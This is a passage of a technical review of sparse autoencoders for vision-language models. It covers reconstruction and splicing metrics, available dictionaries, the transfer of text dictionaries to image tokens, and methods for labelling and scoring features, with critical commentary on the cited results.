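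The two recipes differ most in sparsity. Zhang and colleagues allow about fifty times as many active features per token as Rajaram and colleagues, although both work in the language layers of LLaVA-NeXT models. More active features can capture minor details of a patch, but a person then has more of them to read. The recipes also differ in model, data, width and SAE type, so their results can't show which sparsity is better. A newcomer would do well to train SAEs at several sparsity levels and compare the reconstructions.

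### Explained variance

The usual first check is R², the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. On vectors that the SAE did not train on, it is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where x̄ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Pach and colleagues measured how R² depends on K, using Matryoshka dictionaries on CLIP's final output:

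| K | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 74.9% |

The first few features improve reconstruction the most. R² rises by an average of about 3.3 points per added feature between K = 1 and K = 10, but by less than 0.3 points per added feature between K = 20 and K = 50. Smaller values of K also produced features that respond to images that are more alike, according to the researchers' monosemanticity score. They chose K = 20 as a compromise between reconstruction and monosemanticity.

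Pach and colleagues give an expansion factor of 16 for this series, but elsewhere they report 77.6% explained variance for that factor at K = 20 and 66.8% for a factor of 1. The series therefore probably describes a dictionary no wider than the activation vector. If so, widening the dictionary can improve reconstruction as much as using more active features, since the wider dictionary explains more variance with 20 active features than the narrow one does with 50.

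Width doesn't help everywhere, however. At layer 11, R² for BatchTopK fell slightly, from 74.7% at factor 1 to 73.5% at factor 64.

An SAE can have a good R² and still fail almost entirely to reconstruct a printed word that the model's answer depends on, because a word that covers a few patches accounts for little of the total variance. High-norm tokens also distort R², because they can contribute much of the variance. R² is more informative when reported separately for image positions, text positions, and patches that contain the objects or writing under study.

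### Splicing and loss recovered

Splicing tests whether the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to make predictions. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the predictions become, usually by the increase in cross-entropy loss. This loss is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability.

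To express the damage as a fraction, researchers compare it with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{spliced}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}}$$

Rajaram and colleagues computed this on held-out ShareGPT4V samples, splicing in the reconstructions at image positions, at text positions and at both. They describe the results as fairly competitive with those for language-only models.

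The fraction of loss recovered can be high even when the reconstruction makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. Suppose the original loss is 1.5, zeros raise it to 9.5, and the reconstruction gives 1.9. The fraction is then (9.5 − 1.9)/(9.5 − 1.5) = 95%, yet the typical probability of the correct token, e to the power of minus the loss, has fallen from 22% to 15%. The fraction is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much, so it is best to report all three losses alongside it.

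Rajaram and colleagues also ran the spliced model on three sets of questions about images: MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. Accuracy fell only slightly when they spliced in reconstructions at all image positions, but when they did so at the text positions too, it dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

They attribute this collapse to a shift between the training and test data. The SAEs had trained mostly on captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks pose complex multiple-choice questions. The same dictionaries had good loss recovered on held-out captions, which supports this explanation. But loss recovered is a lenient measure, and an average of five active features may be too few for a difficult question. Training an otherwise identical SAE on multiple-choice questions would help separate the two explanations. In either case, good results on captions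 don't show that a dictionary can stand in for the model's activations on other tasks.

The good result at image positions also needs a control. In this model, setting the image positions to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of its descriptions. If the benchmark answers also depend little on those positions, even a bad reconstruction would pass the test at layers 16, 20 and 24. Running the benchmark with the same positions set to zero would show how much the score depends on them. The result at layer 8 is more informative because the model still depends on its image positions there.

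Researchers can also train an SAE to do well at splicing. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries with a second loss term that measures how far the spliced model's next-token probabilities depart from the original model's. This term favours features that matter for the model's predictions, but it also means a good splicing score is no longer an independent check on those dictionaries.

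### Dictionaries for newer models

Training from scratch is unnecessary if someone has already published a suitable dictionary, but the largest recent releases come from work on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, provides dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The three largest models accept images. McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries on activations from text resembling Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the chat versions of the models, they fine-tuned the dictionaries on users' prompts from two open text datasets and the models' own replies. They describe no image data, so the dictionaries were apparently trained without image tokens.

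The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have the advantage of scale. The previous generation, *Gemma Scope* (2024), used 4 to 16 billion text tokens per dictionary, about three to eleven times as many as Rajaram and colleagues used. Gemma Scope 2 offers widths from about 16,000 to a million features at several sparsity levels. It also includes some dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, which is useful because two training runs can learn partly different features.

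Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-Scope release contains 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. One of them, trained on the residual stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, has about 128,000 features and an L0 of 100. It is unclear whether any of the training data included image tokens, so it is worth checking this before relying on the dictionaries for images. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model, but its training data is a coding corpus of 110 million tokens per dictionary.

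Researchers such as Zhou have trained their own Qwen-VL dictionaries for particular experiments. InternVL, another family of open vision-language models, appears to have no public suite of dictionaries on the scale of Gemma Scope 2. Anyone who needs a ready-made dictionary trained on image tokens in the language layers can use the LLaVA-NeXT checkpoints from Zhang and colleagues or Rajaram and colleagues.

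## Using a dictionary trained on text to read image tokens

Researchers who want features for the language layers of a vision-language model may not need to train a dictionary. Published text dictionaries such as Gemma Scope already have labels, which are short descriptions of each feature written by a language model and listed on the website Neuronpedia. If image tokens activated the same features as text, researchers could run a photograph of a bus through the model, look up the features active at the image positions and find a label such as "references to buses".

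Reusing a dictionary trained on text would save a lot of work. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets and colleagues estimate that training Gemma Scope took about a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, and that relabelling the features for Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a dictionary trained only on text and still responded to pictures of the bridge, but this one example doesn't show that most features transfer to images.

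### Measuring the fit

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model to test this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model, with a single trainable matrix. They kept the weights of both networks fixed, so the text dictionaries still matched the language model, and the matrix had to map images into a space that the language model already used for text. The model works but is fairly weak, scoring 39.6 on the image-question benchmark GQA, against 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

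At each language layer, Venhoff and colleagues applied the text dictionary to the vectors at the image positions. They measured the average squared reconstruction error and the share of the dictionary's features that are active on an average token. If image tokens fit the dictionary, both numbers should be close to their values for text. For the comparison, they put the image's content into words, so the bus example would be "Consider the following information: The bus is red. What colour is the bus?" This baseline also accounts for a mismatch unrelated to images, since the dictionaries come from the base version of Gemma and not the chat version.

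A low error doesn't guarantee that the labels make sense, so they also computed a match rate. They took the three features with the highest activations across all image positions and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the image. Before choosing the three, they removed features that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used for labelling. Features this common reveal little about any particular image and could otherwise fill the top three.

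Reconstruction error, sparsity and match rate all converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the image tokens had high reconstruction error, activated many features and rarely produced a matching label. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the language model gradually maps visual information onto its text features.

The match rate is lenient because an image needs only one good label out of three, and the three come from the strongest activations in the whole image. The rate is therefore weak evidence about a typical patch. A broad label such as "references to buildings" would match many photographs by chance. Scoring the same labels against a different image would show how often this happens.

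Chen, Gallifant and colleagues saw a similar trend in an informal write-up on the forum LessWrong. They applied a text dictionary for Gemma-2B to a LLaVA-style model built on Gemma-2B, using small pictures from the CIFAR-100 dataset. At layer 0, the feature activated by the most dolphin pictures had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, 88 of 100 dolphin pictures activated a feature for underwater animals and marine research.

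Their pictures of clouds show another problem with text labels. At layer 12, 89 of the 100 pictures activated a feature whose label was about cloud computing. The feature probably responds to several senses of the word "cloud", and its label describes the sense that was common in the text. A judge comparing this label with the picture would reject it, even though the feature helps identify clouds.

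Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the feature activations and report nearly the same accuracy as with the vision encoder. This shows that the activations retain information about the image, but the labels could still be wrong, because a classifier can learn to recognize dolphins from a feature labeled "cooking recipes".

### Gemma and LLaMA give different results

Kravets and colleagues repeated the test with three language models. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, image tokens again came to fit the text dictionaries in the later layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the error and the number of active features stayed high and the match rate stayed low throughout the network. Late alignment therefore doesn't occur in every language model that receives images through a projector.

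However, the dictionaries could be the cause, since each model family had its own. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and LLaMA Scope uses TopK training, and the two may handle unfamiliar vectors differently. Testing a second set of dictionaries on the same LLaMA model would help separate the two explanations.

*LatentLens* provides some evidence that the image tokens in LLaMA models resemble text. Its method, which needs no dictionary, runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores each word's vector in context. It then describes an image token by the words whose stored vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. GPT-5 judges whether any of the five nearest words fits the image. In nine combinations of frozen encoders and language models, three of them with LLaMA3-8B, roughly 60% to 85% of image tokens had a fitting word at almost every layer.

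This test is lenient too, because it accepts a word that describes something elsewhere in the image. The stored words also come from captions, so even a poor match will tend to be a word for something visible. The LLaMA version differs slightly from the one Kravets and colleagues used. Still, the result suggests that image tokens can be close to text vectors in direction but fit a text dictionary badly.

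### Evidence for early alignment

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, criticise reconstruction error and sparsity as indirect measures and test individual concepts instead. For the word "Jupiter", their method works as follows:

1. Record the word's activation at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtract the average activation of 100 other words.
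2. Start from a grey image and adjust it over 600 steps so that its patch vectors, minus those of a plain grey image, point in the same direction as the word's vector.
3. Show the finished image to GPT-5, which played no part in the optimisation, and ask what it depicts.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It had received the category as a hint, so random guessing would get about a quarter of the seasons right. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals. It failed to recognise the images for famous people and nationalities at every layer.

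The trend over layers is almost the reverse of what Venhoff and colleagues found. Recognition was highest in the early layers, collapsed at layers 15 and 20, and partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. InternVL 3 8B, which Wybitul and colleagues tested only on animals, showed no such collapse. They note that a failed image doesn't prove a lack of alignment, since the optimisation itself may have failed.

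The experiment shows that an optimised image can match the word's vector, but such an image may be unlike any photograph, so ordinary images may not match it. In a smaller test with real photographs, the vector for "apple" in the early and late layers of Gemma 3 was more similar to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". In the middle layers, both words' vectors were closer to white noise than to either fruit.

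### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose the text vector for "dog" is t + d and the image vector is m + d, where d represents the dog, t is common to all text, and m is common to all images. Wybitul and colleagues subtract a baseline from each vector, which leaves d in both, so the two match perfectly. A text dictionary has to reconstruct all of m + d. If it has no features for m, the error will be large even though text and images share the direction for "dog".

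Vector length also matters. A longer vector has a larger squared error for the same proportional error, and it can push more features over their activation thresholds. *LatentLens* and Wybitul et al. both use cosine similarity, which ignores length. Subtracting the mean image vector and rescaling the image tokens before applying the dictionary could show how much of the misfit comes from an offset or from length.

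Image tokens may also need a dictionary from a different layer. *LatentLens* reports that image tokens in early layers, and even at the input, are often most similar to text vectors from middle layers such as 8 or 16. A dictionary trained on text at layer 1 would then be the wrong one for an image token at layer 1. Applying the layer-8 dictionary to early image tokens would test this.

Differences between models remain. Kravets and colleagues used the same measures on Gemma and LLaMA and got different results, and the middle-layer collapse occurred in Gemma 3 but not in InternVL.

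None of these measures shows whether the model uses the shared directions. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-NeXT 7B by steering image tokens with vectors made from text. They added the difference between two class vectors at all image positions, as they had with vectors computed from images. The text vectors came either from the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into word scores, or from the activations of the class names at the same layer. Both did no better than random vectors and much worse than the vectors computed from images.

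A constant offset between text and images can't explain this failure, because subtracting one text vector from another cancels whatever they have in common. Rajaram and colleagues think text-like features appear mainly in later layers, where the model no longer uses the image positions for its descriptions. The layer mismatch could also be responsible, since they took their text activations from the same layer they steered. Adding text vectors from the middle layers to image tokens in the early layers would be a fairer test. They also didn't test features from a text dictionary, so some of those might still work.

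*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more favourable claim for text-derived vectors, including those from sparse autoencoders. The two claims are compatible if such vectors can help a model answer questions about an image without replacing the object it sees.

### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the model. Their method, VISTA, trains a linear projector between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model, and adds the text dictionary's reconstruction error to the usual loss:

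$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert v^{(l)} - \hat{v}^{(l)} \rVert_2^2$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the answer text, v^(l) are the image-token vectors at language layer l, v̂^(l) are their reconstructions, and M is the set of layers where the extra term applies. The researchers chose the first five layers. If the dictionary reconstructs the image tokens badly at one of these layers, training adjusts the projector so that its outputs lead to vectors the dictionary can express.

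With this extra loss, image tokens had about the same reconstruction error and sparsity as text from the first layer on, even in LLaMA. Training directly minimised the error in the first five layers, so low error there is unsurprising. The match rate is better evidence because it isn't part of the loss. For Gemma-2-2B with images encoded by DINOv2, the extra loss made the match rate about three times as high on average. It reached 0.63 on images like those in training and 0.58 on a set that included sketches, paintings and clip art.

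How often a feature fires in the right place depends strongly on the vision encoder. Kravets and colleagues took the top three features for each of 380 photographs, kept those whose labels named an object in the picture, and checked whether the most active token lay inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, the token was inside the box in 20.1% of cases for CLIP, 70.2% for I-JEPA (an encoder trained to predict the representations of hidden image regions) and 92.7% for DINOv2. If the boxes covered a fifth of the picture on average, a randomly chosen token would fall inside them about as often as CLIP's most active token did.

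The researchers attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image. But CLIP's accuracy rose to 64.2% with Gemma-2-9B and was 26.1% with LLaMA, so the encoder can't be the only cause. DINOv2 stayed above 91% with all three language models.

### Removing and replacing objects

To test whether the model uses the text features, Kravets and colleagues edited single objects in 100 photographs by changing the tokens inside the object's bounding box. For example, they subtracted ten times the decoder direction for "cat" to remove a cat, or added ten times the direction for "dog" to replace it with a dog. They edited only the first two or three language layers. A language model then gave the new description 2 points if the edit worked and the rest was still accurate, 1 if the edit worked but the description contained invented details, and 0 if the edit failed.

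VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 points for removal and 1.46 for replacement. The best methods that steer CLIP with a vision dictionary scored 1.06 and 0.99, so the reported gains are 35% and 47%. For removal, the gain comes almost entirely from avoiding invented details. VISTA removed the object in 96 of 100 cases and the best CLIP method in 95, but VISTA did so without invented details in 47 cases and the CLIP method in only 11. For replacement, VISTA also succeeded more often, in 87 cases against 65.

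This comparison changes the encoder along with the method. The effect of the extra loss is clearer when the encoder stays the same, as in these results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Encoder | Localisation accuracy with VISTA | Removal score, without → with the extra loss | Replacement score, without → with | GQA score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 | 42.95 → 41.00 |
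| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 | 40.46 → 39.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 | 43.50 → 42.10 |

For DINOv2, almost all edits fail without the extra loss, and most work with it. For CLIP, the loss lowers both scores, and they are lower than those of the methods that steer CLIP directly. VISTA's success therefore doesn't carry over to the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses.

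The low scores without the extra loss agree with Rajaram and colleagues' finding, here with features from a text dictionary. Part of the difference could still come from fixing the steering strength at ten, because the same edit would be relatively stronger if the extra loss made the image vectors shorter. Trying several strengths on both versions would settle this.

Removal is difficult in its own way because subtracting "cat" gives the model no information about what is behind the cat. In one example, the description of a cat on a couch became a description of a person on a couch.

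The size and direction of the extra loss's effect on ordinary performance depend on the combination of encoder and language model. With Gemma-2-2B, GQA scores fell by between one and two points for all three encoders. With LLaMA, they rose for all three, including from 41.03 to 51.61 for DINOv2. With Gemma-2-9B, the score for DINOv2 barely changed, while the score for CLIP fell from 49.62 to 44.16. Anyone who uses VISTA would therefore need to measure the effect for their own combination.

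VISTA shows that a projector can be trained to express images in text features. Because this training makes the image tokens fit those features, the result isn't evidence that an ordinary model's image tokens fit them. The method also can't explain an existing LLaVA model, since retraining the projector produces a different model.

### Adapting the dictionary instead

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the dictionary. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) continued training text dictionaries on activations from three vision-language models (LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B). They used 50,000 image-question pairs, so adapting a dictionary takes far less data than training one from scratch.

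Batra and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction before and after this training. Directions in early layers rotated more when the training data included image tokens than when it contained only text tokens. They attribute this to a gap between the projector's outputs and the language model's own activations. The result fits the poor reconstruction that Venhoff and colleagues found in early layers, and it comes from ready-made models instead of one built for the experiment.

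Because of these rotations, Batra and colleagues did the rest of their work with dictionaries trained only on text positions, which also hold visual information. Someone who wants to read the image positions can use the cosine similarity to judge which labels may still apply. A feature whose direction has barely moved can provisionally keep its old label, but one that has rotated a long way needs a new label based on the images that activate it.

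## Labelling features and scoring the labels

Each feature in a newly trained dictionary has a direction and a list of activation values but no label. Someone has to look at the images that activate feature 607, for example, to find that they show French fries. At a minute per feature, a person would need more than 2,000 hours to label all 131,072 features in the dictionary that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA-NeXT, so they had a larger vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, write the labels. Each label is a guess from a few examples, so researchers also need a way to check it.

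### From top images to a label

The pipeline has six steps:

1. Run 46,684 images through the model and record the feature activations at 576 image positions, which cover the whole picture once. Storing every feature at every position would take about 3.5 trillion numbers. TopK leaves at most 256 features active at each position, so about 6.9 billion are enough.
2. For each feature and each image, average the activation over the 576 positions.
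3. Take the five images with the highest averages.
4. Black out everything in these images except the patches where the feature is most active.
5. Ask LLaVA-OneVision-72B what the visible regions have in common. If it finds no pattern, it replies that it can't produce an explanation.
6. Have a smaller language model shorten the answer, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks" to "Train tracks".

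The images come from LLaVA's own training data and several other datasets.

### Scoring a label by overlap

To score a label, Zhang and colleagues give it to GroundingDINO and SAM, two networks that together find and outline whatever matches a phrase. If the label is right, the outlined region S should coincide with the region A where the feature is active. The score is the intersection over union:

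$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the regions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. A feature labelled "railway tracks" scored 0.69. A second measure uses CLIP to compute the similarity between the label and the images that activate the feature most strongly.

They scored 5,000 features this way, and a language model sorted the labels into six types of concept. GPT-4o also judged whether 600 labels fitted the active regions, and two human experts judged each of 60 labels. The last two columns give the share of labels that the judges accepted.

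| Concept type | IoU | IoU, random images | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.007 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.01 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
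| Colour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

A label with an IoU of 0.20 can still be correct. If a bus covers 100 patches and a feature fires on 20 of them and nowhere else, the label "bus" gets an IoU of 0.20. The label may be correct, because a feature can represent the whole bus while firing on only part of it. With the same IoU, the label may also be too broad, if the 20 patches are all headlights.

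The low score for colours may come partly from the segmentation. GroundingDINO and SAM are good at outlining objects, but it is unclear what they should outline for "red" in a photograph of a red bus in front of a red traffic light. Zhang and colleagues point out that some labels with a low IoU still describe the active regions accurately. Scoring the labels against colour regions marked by people would remove this source of error. But the human judges accepted only 60% of the colour labels, so some of those labels are probably wrong.

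The human judges were stricter than GPT-4o overall, and especially for scenes, parts and colours. If the 60 labels were split evenly, each type has only ten, so the differences between types could easily be chance. The overall gap is better evidence that GPT-4o accepts some labels a person would reject. (The six GPT-4o rates average 0.91, a little more than the total of 0.89 in the paper.)

The random-image baseline of 0.005 mainly shows that features are sparse. The researchers computed it by replacing the five top images with five random ones. Most features are inactive on most images, so the active region is usually empty and the IoU is zero whatever the label. A more informative baseline would keep the top images and use another feature's label.

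IoU values from different SAEs are also hard to compare. To study the effect of depth, Zhang and colleagues trained three more SAEs and scored 100 features. The IoU was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. Their main SAE, also at layer 25, scored 0.20, so changing the SAE and the sample of features made about as much difference as moving from layer 25 to layer 32.

### What the average and the top five leave out

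Averaging over all positions favours images where a feature is active over a large area. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on the six patches of a street sign and 0 elsewhere in a photograph of 576 patches. Its average for that image is 60/576, or about 0.10. In another photograph, the feature has an activation of 0.5 on 200 patches of brick wall and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 100/576, or about 0.17. The wall ranks higher even though the sign activates the feature 20 times as strongly. If the dataset contains enough walls like this, the feature will be labelled "brick wall".

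Ranking images by their highest single activation would put the sign first, but one high-norm token could then determine the ranking. Ranking the images both ways and comparing the labels takes little work because the activations are already stored.

Small details can also be missing from the 576 positions. LLaVA-NeXT encodes enlarged pieces of an image as well as the whole image, but Zhang and colleagues used only the whole image when they chose examples. A feature for small print might respond mainly to the enlarged pieces, where the print is legible, so its best examples would rank low.

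Five images are also a tiny sample, about 0.01% of the dataset. Suppose the top five for a feature all show red double-decker buses in London. The same feature may fire on trams at half its maximum activation and on any red vehicle at a tenth. A labeller that sees only the top five can't distinguish a feature for London buses from one for large red objects. Adding images from the middle and bottom of the feature's activation range would help, as would images that separate the possibilities, such as a green bus and a red van.

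Zhang and colleagues also scored each label on the same five images the labeller used to write it, so a label that describes a coincidence in those images can get a good score. Scoring labels on the top images from a second dataset would catch some of these errors. It still wouldn't show how often a bus feature stays off when a bus is present, because the feature fires strongly on every test image.

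The labeller sometimes finds no common pattern for a feature. Comparisons between pipelines need to account for whether each one counts such features as failures or excludes them from the average, since excluding them would favour a labeller that leaves difficult features unlabelled.

### The monosemanticity score

Some features have no single meaning to describe, and it is useful to know this before labelling them. Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure it with a monosemanticity score (MS), which needs no label. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, and pairs that activate the feature strongly count for more:

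$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here s_nm is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m from a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. The activations a are first rescaled so that the feature's lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

Take a feature with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three images and 0 on all the others. Any pair that includes one of the others has a weight of 0, which leaves three pairs:

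| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Images 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Images 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.98 | | 0.746 |

The score is 0.746/0.98, or about 0.76. The third image is unlike the other two, but it hardly lowers the score because it activates the feature only weakly.

This formula, from the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, is the one to implement. An earlier version divides by the number of all pairs in the dataset instead of the total weight. Dividing by just the three pairs in the table would lower the score to 0.746/3, or about 0.25, and every pair with a weight of 0 would lower it further. The earlier version reports scores up to 1.00, so the researchers can't have divided by the number of pairs. If a feature fires on 50 of 50,000 images, only about one pair in a million has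 any weight, so the score would be near zero even if the 50 images were identical.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues ran a study with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 1,000 questions compared two features or neurons, showing a grid of the 16 images that most strongly activated each one. Three people answered each question by choosing the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and the majority decided.

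The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than a coin toss, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose steadily to 100% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9. (The earlier version gives 79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5%.)

The overall agreement rate of 82.8% depends on which pairs the researchers chose. They included about as many pairs with large score differences as with small ones, but large differences are rare in a typical dictionary. In one dictionary in the study, the scores averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two features picked at random would usually have similar scores, and people would agree with the ranking less often. The score is therefore good at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones but poor at ranking features of similar quality.

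The scores also depend on the encoder that measures similarity. CLIP's original neurons average 0.01 when DINOv2 compares the images and 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model does. Under DINOv2, the neurons' scores are also almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. This is probably because neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image. After rescaling, most image pairs then have similar weights, so the score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs. A neuron could have 16 very similar top images and still score 0.01. So some of the large gap between neurons and SAE features comes from sparsity.

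A feature that fires on very few images can get an extreme score by chance. For example, a feature that fires on only two near-duplicate images scores close to 1. This may be why the best feature reaches 1.00 in every CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues tested with an expansion factor of 64, while the average feature scores between 0.03 and 0.18. Checking how many images a high-scoring feature fires on can help identify such cases.

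The score's main weakness for this report is that it measures how alike whole images look. A feature for the colour red might fire on buses, apples and lipstick. It has one clear meaning, but DINOv2 would probably give the images a low similarity score. A feature that fires on the word STOP on signs, T-shirts and screens has the same problem. The user study can't settle whether such features are good, because its participants also judged whether the images looked alike. A low score is therefore a poor reason to discard a possible attribute or text-reading feature.

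### Labelling a feature by switching it on

The methods so far describe a feature by what activates it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, label it by what it does to the model's description of an image. They give a vision-language model a plain white picture. At one layer of the vision encoder, they add the decoder direction d of the chosen feature to the vector h at every patch:

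$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha d \quad \text{for every patch } j$$

The researchers tell the model that the image highlights a visual or semantic element and ask it to describe the element in one sentence. If the feature stands for buses, the model should describe a bus. The researchers chose the strength α using 500 features set aside for this purpose. Black images and random noise gave results similar to those from white images.

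This method doesn't require searching a dataset, so its labels don't depend on which photographs the researchers had. It needs a vision encoder attached to a language model. Ferrando and colleagues used the encoders of Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B, and trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on ImageNet.

They compared these labels with labels from two versions of the top five images. One version masked the inactive patches, as Zhang and colleagues do, and the other marked the active patches on the whole image with a green heat map. In a combined method, they showed the model the top five images while adding the feature's direction.

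All labels were for the same features, and the researchers scored them on images that had not been used for labelling. Besides computing IoU, they generated images from each label and measured how strongly the feature responded to them compared with random ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for this comparison is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does.

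| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer: IoU | AUROC | Gemma 3, later layer: IoU | AUROC | InternVL3, middle layer: IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a white image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.204 | 0.773 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.194 | 0.782 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heat map | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.186 | 0.857 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Combined, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.196 | 0.810 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
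| Combined, heat map | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 0.908 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Steering alone matches the top-image labels on IoU but has the lowest AUROC in all three dictionaries, so its labels are less reliable for predicting what activates a feature. The combined method has the highest AUROC in all three. At Gemma 3's later layer, however, steering alone has the highest IoU, which contradicts Ferrando and colleagues' claim that the combined method is best on every measure.

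### Controls for steering labels

A prompt that says an image highlights something can lead the model to invent an answer. With no feature added, Gemma 3 4B and 12B correctly described the white picture as blank, but the 27B model, which wrote the labels, described a bird in flight. So some "bird" labels may come from the prompt rather than the feature. Running the same prompt with no feature and with a few random directions is a useful check before trusting a steering label, because it shows which descriptions appear anyway.

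Ferrando and colleagues ran controls of this kind on 1,000 features of the Gemma 3 encoder. They produced labels by adding either a random direction of the same length or the direction of a different feature, and then scored them as labels for the original feature:

| Direction added | IoU | AUROC | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.186 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.179 |
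| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.161 |

The AUROC results are good evidence that the labels depend on the feature. The IoU results cast doubt on IoU as a measure, because another feature's label gets about two-thirds of the correct label's score. ImageNet photographs often show one large object, and the segmentation model may outline it even when the phrase doesn't fit. Scoring another feature's label is therefore a more demanding baseline than the comparison with random images. The dictionaries and segmentation methods differ, so we can't subtract 0.138 from the scores of Zhang and colleagues, but the result suggests that their baseline of 0.005 is far too low.

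The CLIP score separates correct from random labels even less well, with 0.186 for correct labels and 0.179 for random ones. Of these measures, AUROC is the most useful for deciding whether a label describes its feature.

### When the label describes the surroundings

Top-image labels can name something that appears next to what the feature responds to. In one example, the top images showed birds in blossoming trees, but the active patches were on the branches. The labeller wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries, and the combined method gave the label "Flowering tree branch".

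To measure how common this is, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features for which the IoU of the two methods differed most and counted those where the steering label described a background but the top-image label described an animal. Heat maps produced 125 such cases in each model, while masks produced 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. The combined method reduced the heat-map counts only to 116 in Gemma 3 and 117 in InternVL3. (For Gemma 3, the paper gives 125 as 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%.)

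These features are extreme cases, so the rate among all features is probably much lower. Steering has no errors in this count because the count includes only features where steering described a background. The clearest difference is between masks and heat maps, since hiding the bird prevents most of these mistakes.

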